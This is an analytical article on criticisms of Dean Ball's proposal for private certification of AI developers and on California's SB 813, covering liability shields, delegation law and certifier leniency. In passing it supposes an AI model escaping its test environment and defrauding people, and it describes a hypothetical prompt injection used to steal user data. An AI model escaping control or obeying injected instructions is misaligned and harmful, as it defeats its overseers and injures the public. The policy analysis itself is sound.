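# Criticisms of Dean Ball's plan for private certification of AI developers

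## What Ball proposed and how California's bill differed

In the spring of 2025, Dean Ball, an American policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, proposed private certification of artificial intelligence (AI) developers. Government would license private bodies to write safety and security standards, and developers that volunteered and met them would gain protection from some lawsuits. Ball described the plan in his newsletter and then in a longer paper. In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney put a version of it into a bill, SB 813. Consumer attorneys, advocacy groups and technology trade associations opposed the bill, and AI policy researchers have criticized the idea behind it. Several of their objections apply to only one of the three texts, because the newsletter post, the paper and the bill differed on whom to protect and from what.

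### The legal background

A tort is a wrongful act that injures someone or damages their property. Tort liability is the duty to compensate the victim, and victims enforce it by suing, mostly in state courts. The central claim in this dispute is negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's April hearing, restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Judges and juries usually decide the required level of care, called the standard of care, case by case after the harm has occurred. A safe harbor, or liability shield, sets conditions in advance, and a party that meets them escapes liability even if a jury would have found it careless.

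Suppose a fraudster uses a company's chatbot to write thousands of convincing emails in the name of a bank. The fraudster is liable, but may be abroad or have no money. The victims might instead sue the chatbot's developer, arguing that a reasonable company would have noticed and blocked such requests. Their claim would concern user misuse, which is harm that a customer causes with a developer's model. Ball thought existing tort law almost certainly applied to AI developers for at least some harms. He also thought lawsuits were a poor way to police the misuse of such a general technology, and his plan offers developers a way to avoid them.

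### The seven steps

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, described the plan for "frontier" AI, the most capable systems at a given moment. The paper dates from April 2025, and its scheme has seven parts:

1. A legislature authorizes a government commission, the licensing body, to license private certifiers. Applicants must show technical and legal credibility, and independence from the industry.
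2. Developers may opt in. A certifier publishes technical standards for safety and security, certifies the developers that meet them, and audits each one yearly.
3. In exchange, a certified developer receives a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The licensing body periodically audits the certifiers and decides whether to license them again.
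5. The safe harbor does not cover a developer that behaves in a reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent way.
6. A certifier can revoke a developer's protection for non-compliance.
7. The licensing body can revoke the license of a certifier that has itself been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations. Every developer under that certifier then loses its protection too.

The fifth step determines how much protection a certified developer gets. Because gross negligence is a far more serious lapse than ordinary carelessness, the developer mainly escapes ordinary negligence claims. In the bank fraud example, the victims would have to show that the developer was reckless, deceived someone, or was grossly negligent. Showing that a reasonable company would have blocked the emails would no longer be enough.

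Ball wanted the licensing body to have strong but narrow powers. It could investigate certifiers and grant or withdraw their licenses, but it would have no broad authority to make rules. The members of a federal body might include the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and appointees of Congress and the President. A state body might include the attorney general and the heads of public research universities. Ball preferred a federal law but expected states to act first, and he designed the certifiers to work across state lines so that companies would not face a different system in each state.

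He put few limits on how certifiers would work because he expected advanced AI to change how regulators work, through automated monitoring for instance, and thought nobody could yet know which methods would be best. For the same reason, he wanted several certifiers to compete. One might specialize in startups, another in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He did think some safeguards were worth encouraging, such as checks for security vulnerabilities in training data, defenses against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), monitoring for illicit requests, and government testing of models before release.

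Ball's plan would still allow many lawsuits against AI developers. He kept all liability under statutes, such as civil rights, consumer protection and environmental laws. He also kept ordinary corporate torts: if a company's badly run data center exploded and damaged the house next door, the homeowner could sue. The liability protection also excluded harm from a developer's own use of its models. For example, if a model escaped from its test environment and started defrauding strangers on the internet, Ball thought the developer "could and likely should face tort liability". He did not intend the scheme to cover self-driving cars, drones or robots, which he tentatively thought existing law could handle, though he allowed that robotics might one day have its own certifiers.

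Ball also offered variants that would protect developers less. A legislature could limit the safe harbor to harms below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. For harms above it, developers might have no protection, or only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning the court would assume the developer took reasonable care unless the victim's evidence showed otherwise. Lawmakers could also replace the safe harbor with such a presumption for all harms. Ball conceded that some developers would then probably stay out of the scheme.

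### Where the idea came from

Ball credited much of the design to Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, who first circulated their proposal as a preprint in December 2019. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments lack the technical means to turn legal requirements into workable controls on AI, while industry bodies have the means but no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Under their scheme, government sets the outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents among autonomous vehicles, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must then buy the services of a licensed regulator of their choice.

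Ball kept Hadfield and Clark's licensed, competing regulators but dropped the obligation to hire one. He also did not ask government to set required outcomes at the start, and suggested that lawmakers could add numerical targets once data on real harms had accumulated. Because developers can choose whether to take part in his plan, Ball relies mainly on a safe harbor from liability to attract them. Hadfield and Clark's plan needs no such incentive because the law compels companies to take part. Objections to the safe harbor therefore apply to Ball's plan and the early bill, but not to compulsory regulatory markets.

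The other source was Fathom, a nonprofit that studies private governance of AI and had made Ball a fellow. In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief strategy officer, wrote that the group presented the idea of private governance to hundreds of people over several months, and that several advisers recommended starting with tort law. Tort law exists in every state, so a standard of care established in one can influence the rest. It also covers physical harm and property damage, two of the group's main near-term worries. Fathom called its certifiers multistakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs, and SB 813 used the same name.

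Fathom sponsored that bill through its advocacy arm, Meridian. In California politics, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often brings the idea to a legislator. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that Fathom hoped to become an MRO itself and considered itself one of the few organizations likely to qualify.

Ball disclosed the fellowship at the top of his post in Hyperdimensional, his newsletter. He wrote that Fathom might pursue state policy on the subject, but that he had played no part in political efforts on any legislation and had not drafted, edited or reviewed the text of any bill. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball was also a fellow, reposted the piece as *Putting Private AI Governance into Action*, dated March 20, 2025. Six days later, McNerney announced SB 813. In a press release from McNerney's office, *McNerney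 Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, Ball called it "a first-of-its-kind bill" that could help government keep pace with AI, and Hadfield also praised it. Ball's endorsement is consistent with his statement about drafting and does not make him responsible for the bill's wording, which differs from his own on several points.

Ball later served in government for four months in 2025, during which he was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to YesPress' profile *Dean Ball*. In September 2025, he published a newsletter piece about working at the White House.

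### The post, the paper and the March 2025 bill

LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that McNerney introduced SB 813 on February 21, 2025, and amended it on March 26. The original text, available in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), dealt with how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. The amendment replaced all of it with a plan that made California's Attorney General the licensing body. The Attorney General would have to designate at least one MRO, and each designation would expire after three years unless the organization won a new one.

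The shield was an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The defendant would have had to prove that an MRO's certification of the AI model or application was in force at the time of the injury.

| | Newsletter post, March 2025 | Paper, April 2025 | SB 813, March 26, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose liability is limited** | Certified AI developers | Certified developers of frontier AI | Any defendant, if the model or application was certified |
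| **For which harms** | Everything covered by tort law in that state | Harms from misuse by others | Personal injury and property damage caused by the model or application |
| **With which exceptions** | Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct | The same conduct; statutory claims, ordinary corporate torts and the developer's own use of its models also stay open to suit | Intentional misconduct |

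The three texts would treat the people defrauded by Ball's escaped model differently. Under the paper, they could sue the developer. Under the newsletter post, they could not unless they proved recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, because its safe harbor covered "all tort liability in that state". Under the March bill, their ability to sue would have depended on whether a court counted stolen money as property damage. The criticism that the plan would excuse developers for their own accidents therefore applies to the post, and to the bill where someone was hurt or property was damaged, but mostly not to the paper.

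The exceptions differ just as sharply. A developer that recklessly rushed out a dangerous product would lose its protection under both of Ball's proposals, but would have kept it under the March bill as long as it intended no harm. Three advocacy groups made this a main point of their opposition, writing that SB 813 would let a developer "recklessly cut corners". Their criticism was right about the March bill but does not apply to Ball's proposals.

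The bill also protected more people. Its liability clause did not specify which defendants it covered, and staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee took it to include developers, businesses that deploy their products, and end users. They gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving fleet, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. By their reading, if a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Ball's plan would not have protected the fleet company, because its safe harbor covers only developers. His paper also left self-driving cars to existing law.

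Ball wanted to certify companies rather than individual models. He argued that developers alter their models almost weekly and that any definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. The bill instead tied its defense to a particular model or application. But it also referred to certifying developers' "heightened care", and the committee's staff could not tell whether MROs were to certify companies, products or both.

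### Supporters and opponents in April 2025

When the bill reached the committee on April 29, 2025, its registered supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote that conventional agencies would struggle to regulate a technology that changes quickly, and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to government.

The business groups California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, as did the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue businesses. The other opponents were the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity Action.

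They reached the same conclusion for mostly different reasons. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise to approve certifiers. Both the Chamber and TechNet complained that the plan gave industry too small a role, and TechNet preferred that the state rely on established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Neither group objected to the shield in the passages that the committee's staff quoted. The shield was the consumer attorneys' main objection, because they argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards and that victims should not lose their claims where the standards were bad. The three advocacy groups also wanted the shield removed, and would have preferred that lawmakers simply require regulation of AI developers.

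The committee approved the bill by ten votes to none, after McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption for developers only. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no liability shield.

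## Vague standards and the handing of public power to private bodies

Under the March 2025 text of SB 813, California's Attorney General would have approved a certifier if its plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the AI it certified. The bill did not specify how much risk was acceptable. The certifier would then have vouched for a developer's "heightened care", presumably more than the ordinary care negligence law already requires, though the bill did not specify how much more. The Attorney General could have revoked the certifier's designation if a model it certified caused "a significant harm", for which the bill gave no threshold in deaths, injuries or dollars.

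Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee found further gaps. The bill defined an MRO circularly, as an entity the Attorney General had designated as an MRO. It required the Attorney General to assess each applicant's independence from the AI industry but gave no standard for judging it. A certifier could tailor its plan to one segment of the AI market and still certify products in every other segment.

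The bill was more specific about the topics a plan had to cover, which included cyberattacks, "malign persuasion", models that act autonomously or escape, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But it gave the Attorney General no benchmark for judging how well a plan addressed them.

### What the Attorney General could not do

The Attorney General could accept or reject a certifier's plan but not modify it. Rejection might have been difficult too, because the bill required the office to designate at least one MRO. The three advocacy groups that opposed the bill thought this duty appeared to apply even if no applicant met the bill's minimum requirements. A court might have disagreed, since each designation depended on a finding that the plan reduced risk acceptably. But Fathom expected only a handful of organizations to qualify, and with so few applicants the Attorney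 General would have had little leverage over their plans.

There were five grounds for revoking a designation: a materially misleading plan, a systematic failure to follow it, a material change that compromised the certifier's independence, methods that new technology had made obsolete, and significant harm from a certified product. The three groups objected to the qualifiers because a certifier could occasionally depart from its plan, or certify models that did repeated but lesser harm, and keep its designation. The Attorney General would also have had trouble detecting grounds for revocation, because certifiers were to audit their own independence and file an annual report, and the committee's staff found no provision for other monitoring.

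The complaint about vague standards also applies to Ball's paper, because he deliberately left their content to the certifiers. He denied the licensing body broad rulemaking power because he feared political interference and mission creep. But he gave it strong powers to investigate and remove certifiers, so the complaint about a weak overseer does not apply.

The bill's opponents disagreed about the remedy. The California Chamber of Commerce asked for objective criteria to replace phrases such as "acceptable mitigation of risk". TechNet preferred established standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute, and pointed out that California's air regulator and its Department of Motor Vehicles had already worked through them. Those bodies are private, so TechNet was not objecting to private standards as such. Its alternative would probably have been slower. The Chamber later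 described established standards bodies as convening thousands of experts "over many years", the kind of delay Ball wanted to avoid. The three advocacy groups, by contrast, objected to any privatization of regulatory authority without much clearer definitions and instructions from lawmakers.

In April 2025, McNerney agreed to let the Attorney General write regulations on conflicts of interest and baseline requirements for certifiers' plans. This answered part of the criticism by granting some of the rulemaking power that Ball had wanted to withhold, but it also added to the office's work. In May, Senate Appropriations Committee staff described the cost to the state Department of Justice of designating MROs as "unknown, potentially significant". The bill still contained the terms "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk" when it reached the Senate floor in January 2026, according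 to the Senate floor analysis.

### Whether anyone can test advanced AI well enough

Better definitions would not help much if nobody can measure what they describe. One reader commented on Ball's Hyperdimensional post that no AI safety assessment they had seen was good enough to support a certification. Ball remarked that insurers avoided the field because nobody could model the risks, and the reader answered that certifiers would have the same problem. Another commenter noted that most standards supported only process audits. These check whether a company follows proper procedures, so a company can pass one and still release a dangerous model.

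Ball largely accepted the description of the field but thought it was already less accurate than it had been a year earlier. He expected testing to be more mature in another year or so, which was the earliest his system could start.

The later evidence is mostly against Ball. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* concedes that the science of measuring AI systems "is young", although Fathom sponsored SB 813. The same input can produce different outputs, so a single test proves little, and an update can change a system that passed last month. Evaluators often cannot see how a model reaches its answers. AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions, are even harder to evaluate. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that an outside auditor often has to test an agent's components separately, then judge whether the whole is probably safe. Rumman Chowdhury, the head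 of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said she has to help every client define what a good result would be. Fathom wants more investment in this work, which gives it a reason to stress the gaps. But Brown and Chowdhury sell evaluations, and would have more to gain from saying their methods were already adequate.

In a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in July 2026, and its staff concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and against what standard. The trade groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but the Alliance for Secure AI, which backed SB 813, also wrote that there were "no reliable standards" for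 who was qualified to test advanced AI.

Lawmakers have gone ahead anyway, mainly with audits of developers' processes. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to report whether they have substantially complied with the law and to assess their internal controls. That is a more modest task than certifying that a model is safe enough for its developer to receive protection from lawsuits. The immaturity of testing is therefore a strong objection to giving certificates legal force now, but a weaker one to licensing several organizations to develop better tests, which Ball hoped competition would encourage.

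Evaluators also need access. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed hacking incidents, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote in Fortune that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. They were arguing for outside verification, but their example shows how little of it existed.

### Leicht's case for keeping expertise in government

Anton Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, agreed with much of Ball's reasoning and thought the proposal strong, but he worried about the rare cases that could do the most damage. A developer that believes its next model will transform the world might not bother to seek certification, because future lawsuits may look trivial by comparison. A legislature could give a government agency the power to stop the release, whereas a certifier could only withhold or withdraw its certificate.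 Leicht made the same point about SB 813 in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, where he wrote that private governance "has no legal basis for intervention". The criticism applies to Ball's post, his paper and the bill, since none of them lets a certifier block a release.

Ball's plan would let government keep its own emergency powers. Leicht replied that officials can recognize a dangerous model only if they regularly examine ordinary commercial ones. Certifiers would do much the same work, so government would have to maintain a second set of experts. With private bodies handling the everyday questions, politicians would have less reason to pay for those experts, and the state's ability to intervene would decay.

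Ball thought government was unlikely to fund such expertise properly. He cited the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips. The controls had bipartisan support, but the bureau lacked money and relied on outdated computer systems. He argued that philanthropists would fund private bodies more reliably. Leicht replied in The Dispatch that giving up on public institutions could be self-fulfilling. Neither offered evidence of how private certification affects public budgets, so the claim that expertise would decay remains a prediction.

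Ball's plan needs some public expertise, because the licensing body must tell good certifiers from bad ones. A reader of Hyperdimensional who worked in mortgage finance drew a parallel with Ginnie Mae, a US government body that backs mortgage securities and relies on private lenders to make the loans. The reader said Ginnie Mae had always been short of staff, and that its lenders tended to be smaller and less well capitalized than those overseen by its better-equipped counterparts.

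Leicht was also concerned that governments increasingly treat advanced AI as a security asset and might exempt the most sensitive models from private certification, arguing that private bodies could not keep their secrets. The most important development would then happen outside the system, or favored developers would escape rules that bound their rivals. Governments might instead require certifiers to meet expensive security standards. Leicht preferred this option, but it would make it harder for new certifiers to enter the market and would in practice let officials decide which certifiers existed.

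Leicht and Ball made opposite assumptions about trust. Ball expected companies to share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them. Leicht expected companies to find a private body easier to refuse than the government, because they could hardly call direct government oversight a security risk. Both could be right if Ball was describing commercial secrets and Leicht was describing military ones.

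### What the private nondelegation doctrine requires

Giving certifiers the power to block releases would answer Leicht's main objection, but it would also make them much more like government agencies. The US Constitution limits how far government can hand such powers to private parties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the federal government may use private help only if a public agency has authority over the private body and supervises its work.

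The Supreme Court outlined the limits on giving public power to private bodies in two cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), it struck down a law that made wage and hour agreements between the largest producers and their workers binding on smaller producers. The Court objected partly because it was unfair to let businesses regulate their own competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

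In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's use of a private company to help calculate what telecommunications carriers pay into a federal fund. The Commission appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. The Court added that it does not matter how readily an agency accepts a private body's recommendations, as long as they cannot take effect without the agency's approval.

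Ball's plan would not clearly pass that test if Congress enacted it. The licensing body would approve certifiers, but a certifier's standards and its decisions about individual developers would take effect without further approval. The March 2025 bill also barred the Attorney General from changing a certifier's plan, although as a state law it would have faced different constitutional rules.

Alexander Volokh (2023), in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, argued that no single rule against private delegation exists. He separated three questions: whether Congress may give the power away, whether the recipient may hold it, and whether its use will be unjust. He argued that none of these categorically rules out delegation to private bodies. He thought courts should look at specific problems, such as bias or a lack of constraint, which can also make a delegation to a public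 body unlawful. Volokh wrote before *Consumers' Research*, but the Court looked closely in that case at who had the final say, which fits his advice to examine how an arrangement works. A well-designed certification scheme could survive under either approach.

### Horseracing, FINRA and the cost of supervision

Letting a private body enforce rules raises harder questions than letting it give advice. Congress authorized a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to propose national rules on doping and track safety and to help enforce them under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue. Two federal appeals courts have split over whether this arrangement is constitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Fifth Circuit found it defective because the Authority did not need the FTC's permission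 to act and its penalties normally took effect before the FTC reviewed them. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law against a challenge to it as a whole because the FTC could review sanctions and write rules that tightened its control. Petitions to the Supreme Court were pending on September 8, 2026.

Many proposals for AI are instead modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In August 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a history of that arrangement as a warning. The 1934 securities law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC intervening only when needed. After failures in that system, Congress gave the SEC much more power in 1975 to review and change private rules. More recently, in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a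 federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

The Cato Institute argued from this that a loosely supervised private regulator may exercise public power without being accountable to the public, while one supervised strictly enough to satisfy the courts acquires the approvals, appeals and delays that private regulation was supposed to avoid. McNerney had already moved SB 813 toward stricter supervision five weeks after publishing the original scheme, when he agreed to require the Attorney General to issue regulations.

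The dilemma is most serious for a certifier that can keep a product off the market. Cato's article recommended leaving such decisions to a federal agency, or delaying their effect until an agency had reviewed them. Private bodies could still write technical standards and run tests, and several specialized bodies could each answer to an agency that knew the field. This would keep some of the speed of private certification, because technical standards could change continuously and only the coercive decisions would go through the full process.

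### State law and people who never opted in

The federal doctrine concerns grants of federal power, so it would apply to a certification law passed by Congress but not directly to SB 813. States have their own rules on delegation. Volokh's earlier article *The New Private-Regulation Skepticism* described some of these as stricter than the federal doctrine and singled out Texas, where the legislature had let a private foundation charge cotton growers for its boll weevil eradication program and enter their land without permission. The Texas Supreme Court held the arrangement unconstitutional in 1997, though that ruling does not settle what California's constitution allows.

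The Due Process Clause can also limit state schemes, because it restricts private regulators that have a stake in the outcome, especially those that compete with the firms they regulate. Federal antitrust law can apply too where a state lets an industry police itself. Volokh's example was North Carolina's dental board, which was controlled by practicing dentists and drove other teeth-whitening providers out of the state. A certifier run by one AI developer's allies might face similar claims from that developer's rivals, while an independent certifier would face much less legal risk.

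Complaints from developers about Ball's plan are easy to answer, because developers choose whether to take part. But if a certificate protects a developer from a negligence claim, the certifier's decision has reduced the rights of an injured person who never agreed to its standards. The Cato Institute did not discuss this situation, but it argued that private regulators need closer supervision the more power they have "to bind unwilling parties". By that reasoning, voluntary participation by developers solves only part of the problem. The due process concern may be stronger than in *Carter Coal*, since the developer would probably pay the certifier while the victim would have no part in the arrangement.

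One reasonable reply is that a legislature can generally change tort law itself, and that it often attaches legal consequences to private decisions, as when a statute adopts a privately written building code. On this view, lawmakers would limit the claims, and the certificate would merely trigger the limit. The reply is strongest when lawmakers or a public agency have approved the standard. It was weak for the March 2025 bill, under which a private body would have written standards later and the Attorney General could not have changed its plan. Ball's paper falls in between, because his licensing body could remove a certifier but had no broad power to set the certifier's standards. No court tested the argument, because California dropped the liability shield before SB 813 became law.

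### The 2026 bill and the final law

The bill that reached the Senate floor in January 2026 replaced the Attorney General with a new state commission, which would designate certifiers, now called IVOs. By June, the bill had reversed Ball's division of labor by having the seven-member commission write the standards and private auditors apply them. A minimum standard would cover compliance with state law, and an advanced one would identify systems that went well beyond it.

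This gave a public commission responsibility for the standards, but the Chamber raised new objections. In comments to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it argued that no seven people could have the expertise to write standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transportation. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow California's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to publish proposed regulations and take comments. Without that process, the Chamber warned, the state could create "quasi-regulatory standards" outside the usual safeguards. The complaint had some merit because the bill did not make clear whether the standards would be guidance or would affect compliance with other laws. The committee's staff suggested following the act's procedures and setting up working groups of specialists.

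The final law has no commission and instead requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for approving IVOs by January 1, 2028, according to the text on GovBuddy. The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, which must cover cybersecurity lapses, among other things. This addresses a small part of Leicht's concern about secrets. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which gives industry the role that the Chamber and TechNet had wanted.

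The law drops the terms "heightened care", "acceptable mitigation of risk" and "significant harm" without setting a clearer measure of how safe a model must be. It instead bases an IVO's status on its competence to assess risk, and lets each applicant propose its own benchmarks and methods. An IVO can lose that status for failing to follow "appropriate standards", which the law does not define. The law also does not mention the Administrative Procedure Act. But no company has to hire an IVO, and an audit does not decide a lawsuit, so IVOs have far less public power than the certifiers in the March 2025 bill.

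## Whether developers would choose and pay for lenient certifiers

Under Ball's plan, developers would pay the certifiers that judge their safety. A certifier would lose income whenever a developer left for a more lenient competitor, so it could gain by lowering its standards, and its competitors could respond by lowering theirs further. Developers would keep their legal protection even though the public got weaker safety checks in exchange for it.

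Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for business under the March 2025 bill could start "a race to the bottom". One reader who commented on Ball's Hyperdimensional post called this the standard drawback of regulatory markets, and another asked what would stop "a very cavalier private regulator" from offering certificates with as little oversight as possible. Ball had anticipated the objection in the post, writing that developers could easily default to the "lowest common denominator", meaning the certifier with the most relaxed policies.

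The objection does not depend on the liability shield. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 essay from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), also applies it to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to retain licensed certifiers, but developers would typically still select and pay them. Hadfield and Clark's compulsory regulatory markets have the same feature.

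Ball left open who would pay for certification. His post described certifiers as nonprofits, and he hoped philanthropists would support them, but he also expected them to compete on cost, which implies that they would charge fees. A certifier with generous donors could afford to lose a customer, though the donors may have interests of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticized the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of outside evaluators, for its members' substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and former employees.

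There are also very few frontier developers, so losing one could cost a certifier much of its income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many existing assessors as small organizations that can come to rely on regular contracts from a single AI company.

### Credit ratings and bank supervision

In The Dispatch, Leicht compared MROs to credit rating agencies and asked whether private AI regulation risked "another 2008". The agencies had given good ratings to highly risky loans, and serious scrutiny came only after the crash. Leicht was mainly worried about that delay, but the agencies' source of income is just as relevant. The banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, so a strict agency risked losing business.

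According to LawAI, Ball prefers a comparison with bank supervision. Bank examiners see confidential information and work closely with the institutions they oversee, and he wants certifiers to have the same relationship with developers. But American banks have also shopped for regulators, because a lender can change its main federal supervisor by changing its type of charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide did this in 2007 to move to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010, after several of those institutions had failed. The office was a public agency, so public regulators can also have problems when they depend on fees from firms that can choose their regulator.

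Ball has also pointed to London's Alternative Investment Market. A company can list its shares there only if it hires a private "nominated adviser", which confirms that the company meets the admission rules and reports breaches to the stock exchange. The example shows that private advisers can compete for this kind of work, but the company still picks the adviser that vouches for it.

### Independence under the March 2025 bill

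The March bill did little to offset the incentive toward leniency. Certifiers would have audited their own boards and funding for independence. The three advocacy groups that opposed the bill doubted that any organization in the country except Fathom, the bill's sponsor, could meet its requirements.

If the groups were right, developers could not have played certifiers off against each other. But they could have stayed out of the scheme, and a certifier without members would have had no income or influence. Fathom hoped to become a certifier, which means that the group promoting the rules for certifiers expected to work under them, but this does not show that it would have been lenient.

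The conflict-of-interest rules that McNerney accepted in April 2025 would have required reports on certifiers' directors, donors and income from certification. Those reports could have shown when a certifier depended on one large customer, but developers would still have chosen and paid their certifiers.

Business groups complained that certifiers would be too independent. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that excluding industry from MROs would leave out people who knew how to apply requirements at scale. TechNet feared an "overly academic" approach that emphasized public disclosures and overlooked companies' internal testing. The easiest way to meet their concern is to let engineers from AI companies help write standards but not help decide whether their employer has met them. The trade groups appeared to accept this distinction in their later letter, quoted by the Assembly Committee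 on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that called for AI auditors to be independent and face legal consequences for misconduct.

### Ball's main safeguard

Under Ball's plan, if a certifier loses its license, all the developers it certified lose protection. He wanted this rule to steer developers away from certifiers with a reputation for laxity, because an accident by another customer could make them lose protection too.

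His post illustrates this with two invented developers, Ganthropic and BlopenAI, which both use a certifier called ARO. Some people already suspect ARO of being lax. Ganthropic releases a model that is vulnerable to a well-known prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. Reliable defenses exist but require a lot of computing power, and Ganthropic has less than BlopenAI. An attacker uses the flaw to steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. Several state attorneys general investigate and find that ARO had made handshake deals with Ganthropic to "let a few things slide".

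ARO loses its license, and both developers lose their protection. BlopenAI has done nothing wrong and can find another certifier. Ganthropic may struggle to find one, because few certifiers would want the risk.

The safeguard gives BlopenAI a reason to care how ARO treats Ganthropic, which ordinary competition between certifiers would not do. The securities firms that paid for credit ratings had no such reason to worry about an agency's other customers. But BlopenAI could act only on what it knew, and the handshake deals were secret until the investigation, though public suspicion might have warned it away from ARO.

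### When leniency would pay

A developer choosing between a strict and a lenient certifier would compare what it saves with what it might lose. Leaving aside its reputation and its concern for safety, the lenient one pays if:

yearly savings > (chance of a major harm that year) × (chance that the state then revokes the license) × (loss from losing protection)

Suppose, using invented figures, that leniency saves a developer $20 million a year in testing and computing. The chance of a major harm is 5%, the chance of revocation after one is 50%, and losing protection would cost the developer $300 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × $300 million, or $7.5 million, so the developer gains by choosing the lenient certifier. Even if revocation were certain, the expected loss would be only $15 million. With a 50% chance of revocation, the developer would gain from leniency unless losing protection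 cost at least $800 million.

If five developers share a certifier and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a major harm, the chance that at least one does so is about 23%. Each developer's expected loss rises to about $34 million, which is more than it saves. Ball's safeguard could therefore work if the state is willing to revoke the certifier's license and developers find the loss of protection costly even when another developer caused the harm.

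A certifier has more to lose than any one developer, since revocation would end its whole certification business. The Hyperdimensional reader who worked in mortgage finance doubted that the threat of financial ruin would deter certifiers enough. The reader noted that bad loans can take years to fail, and that many of the people responsible for those made before 2008 later returned to the industry. The reader suggested stronger penalties, such as banning individuals from the industry.

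### Why the state might not revoke

Ball told a reader that revoking a certifier's license would be "a really expensive thing for a state to do", so a state would do it only if the harm were severe. He considered this an advantage because certifiers would worry most about the worst harms. In his paper, he called revocation a blunt instrument and wanted the licensing body to use it only for serious misconduct.

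The cost also makes the threat of revocation less believable. In the example with five developers, if the chance of revocation falls from 50% to 10%, each developer's expected loss drops to about $7 million, and choosing a lenient certifier becomes profitable again. The chance might well fall as more developers joined a certifier, because revoking its license would expose more of the industry to lawsuits at once. A developer could then decide that the most popular certifier was the safest choice, even if it was lax. Penalties short of revocation would be easier to use, but the committee's staff noted that the March bill provided for none, whatever the misconduct.

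The deterrent is also weaker if developers that did not cause the harm can, like BlopenAI, easily switch certifiers. Suppose such a developer quickly finds a new certifier and loses only $30 million, while the culprit still loses $300 million. With five developers and a 50% chance of revocation, each one's expected loss is about $10 million, half of what it saves. Making innocent developers wait longer would strengthen the deterrent, but it would also punish them more for someone else's failure.

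### Protection at the time of injury

The March bill's defense depended on whether the developer was certified at the time of the injury, so the plaintiff's claim would still fail if the Attorney General revoked the certifier's designation six months later. The three advocacy groups wrote that if an armed AI drone accidentally shot down a passenger airplane, the drone's developer would keep its protection even if the Attorney General had already taken steps to remove the certifier and the certifier had begun to decertify the developer.

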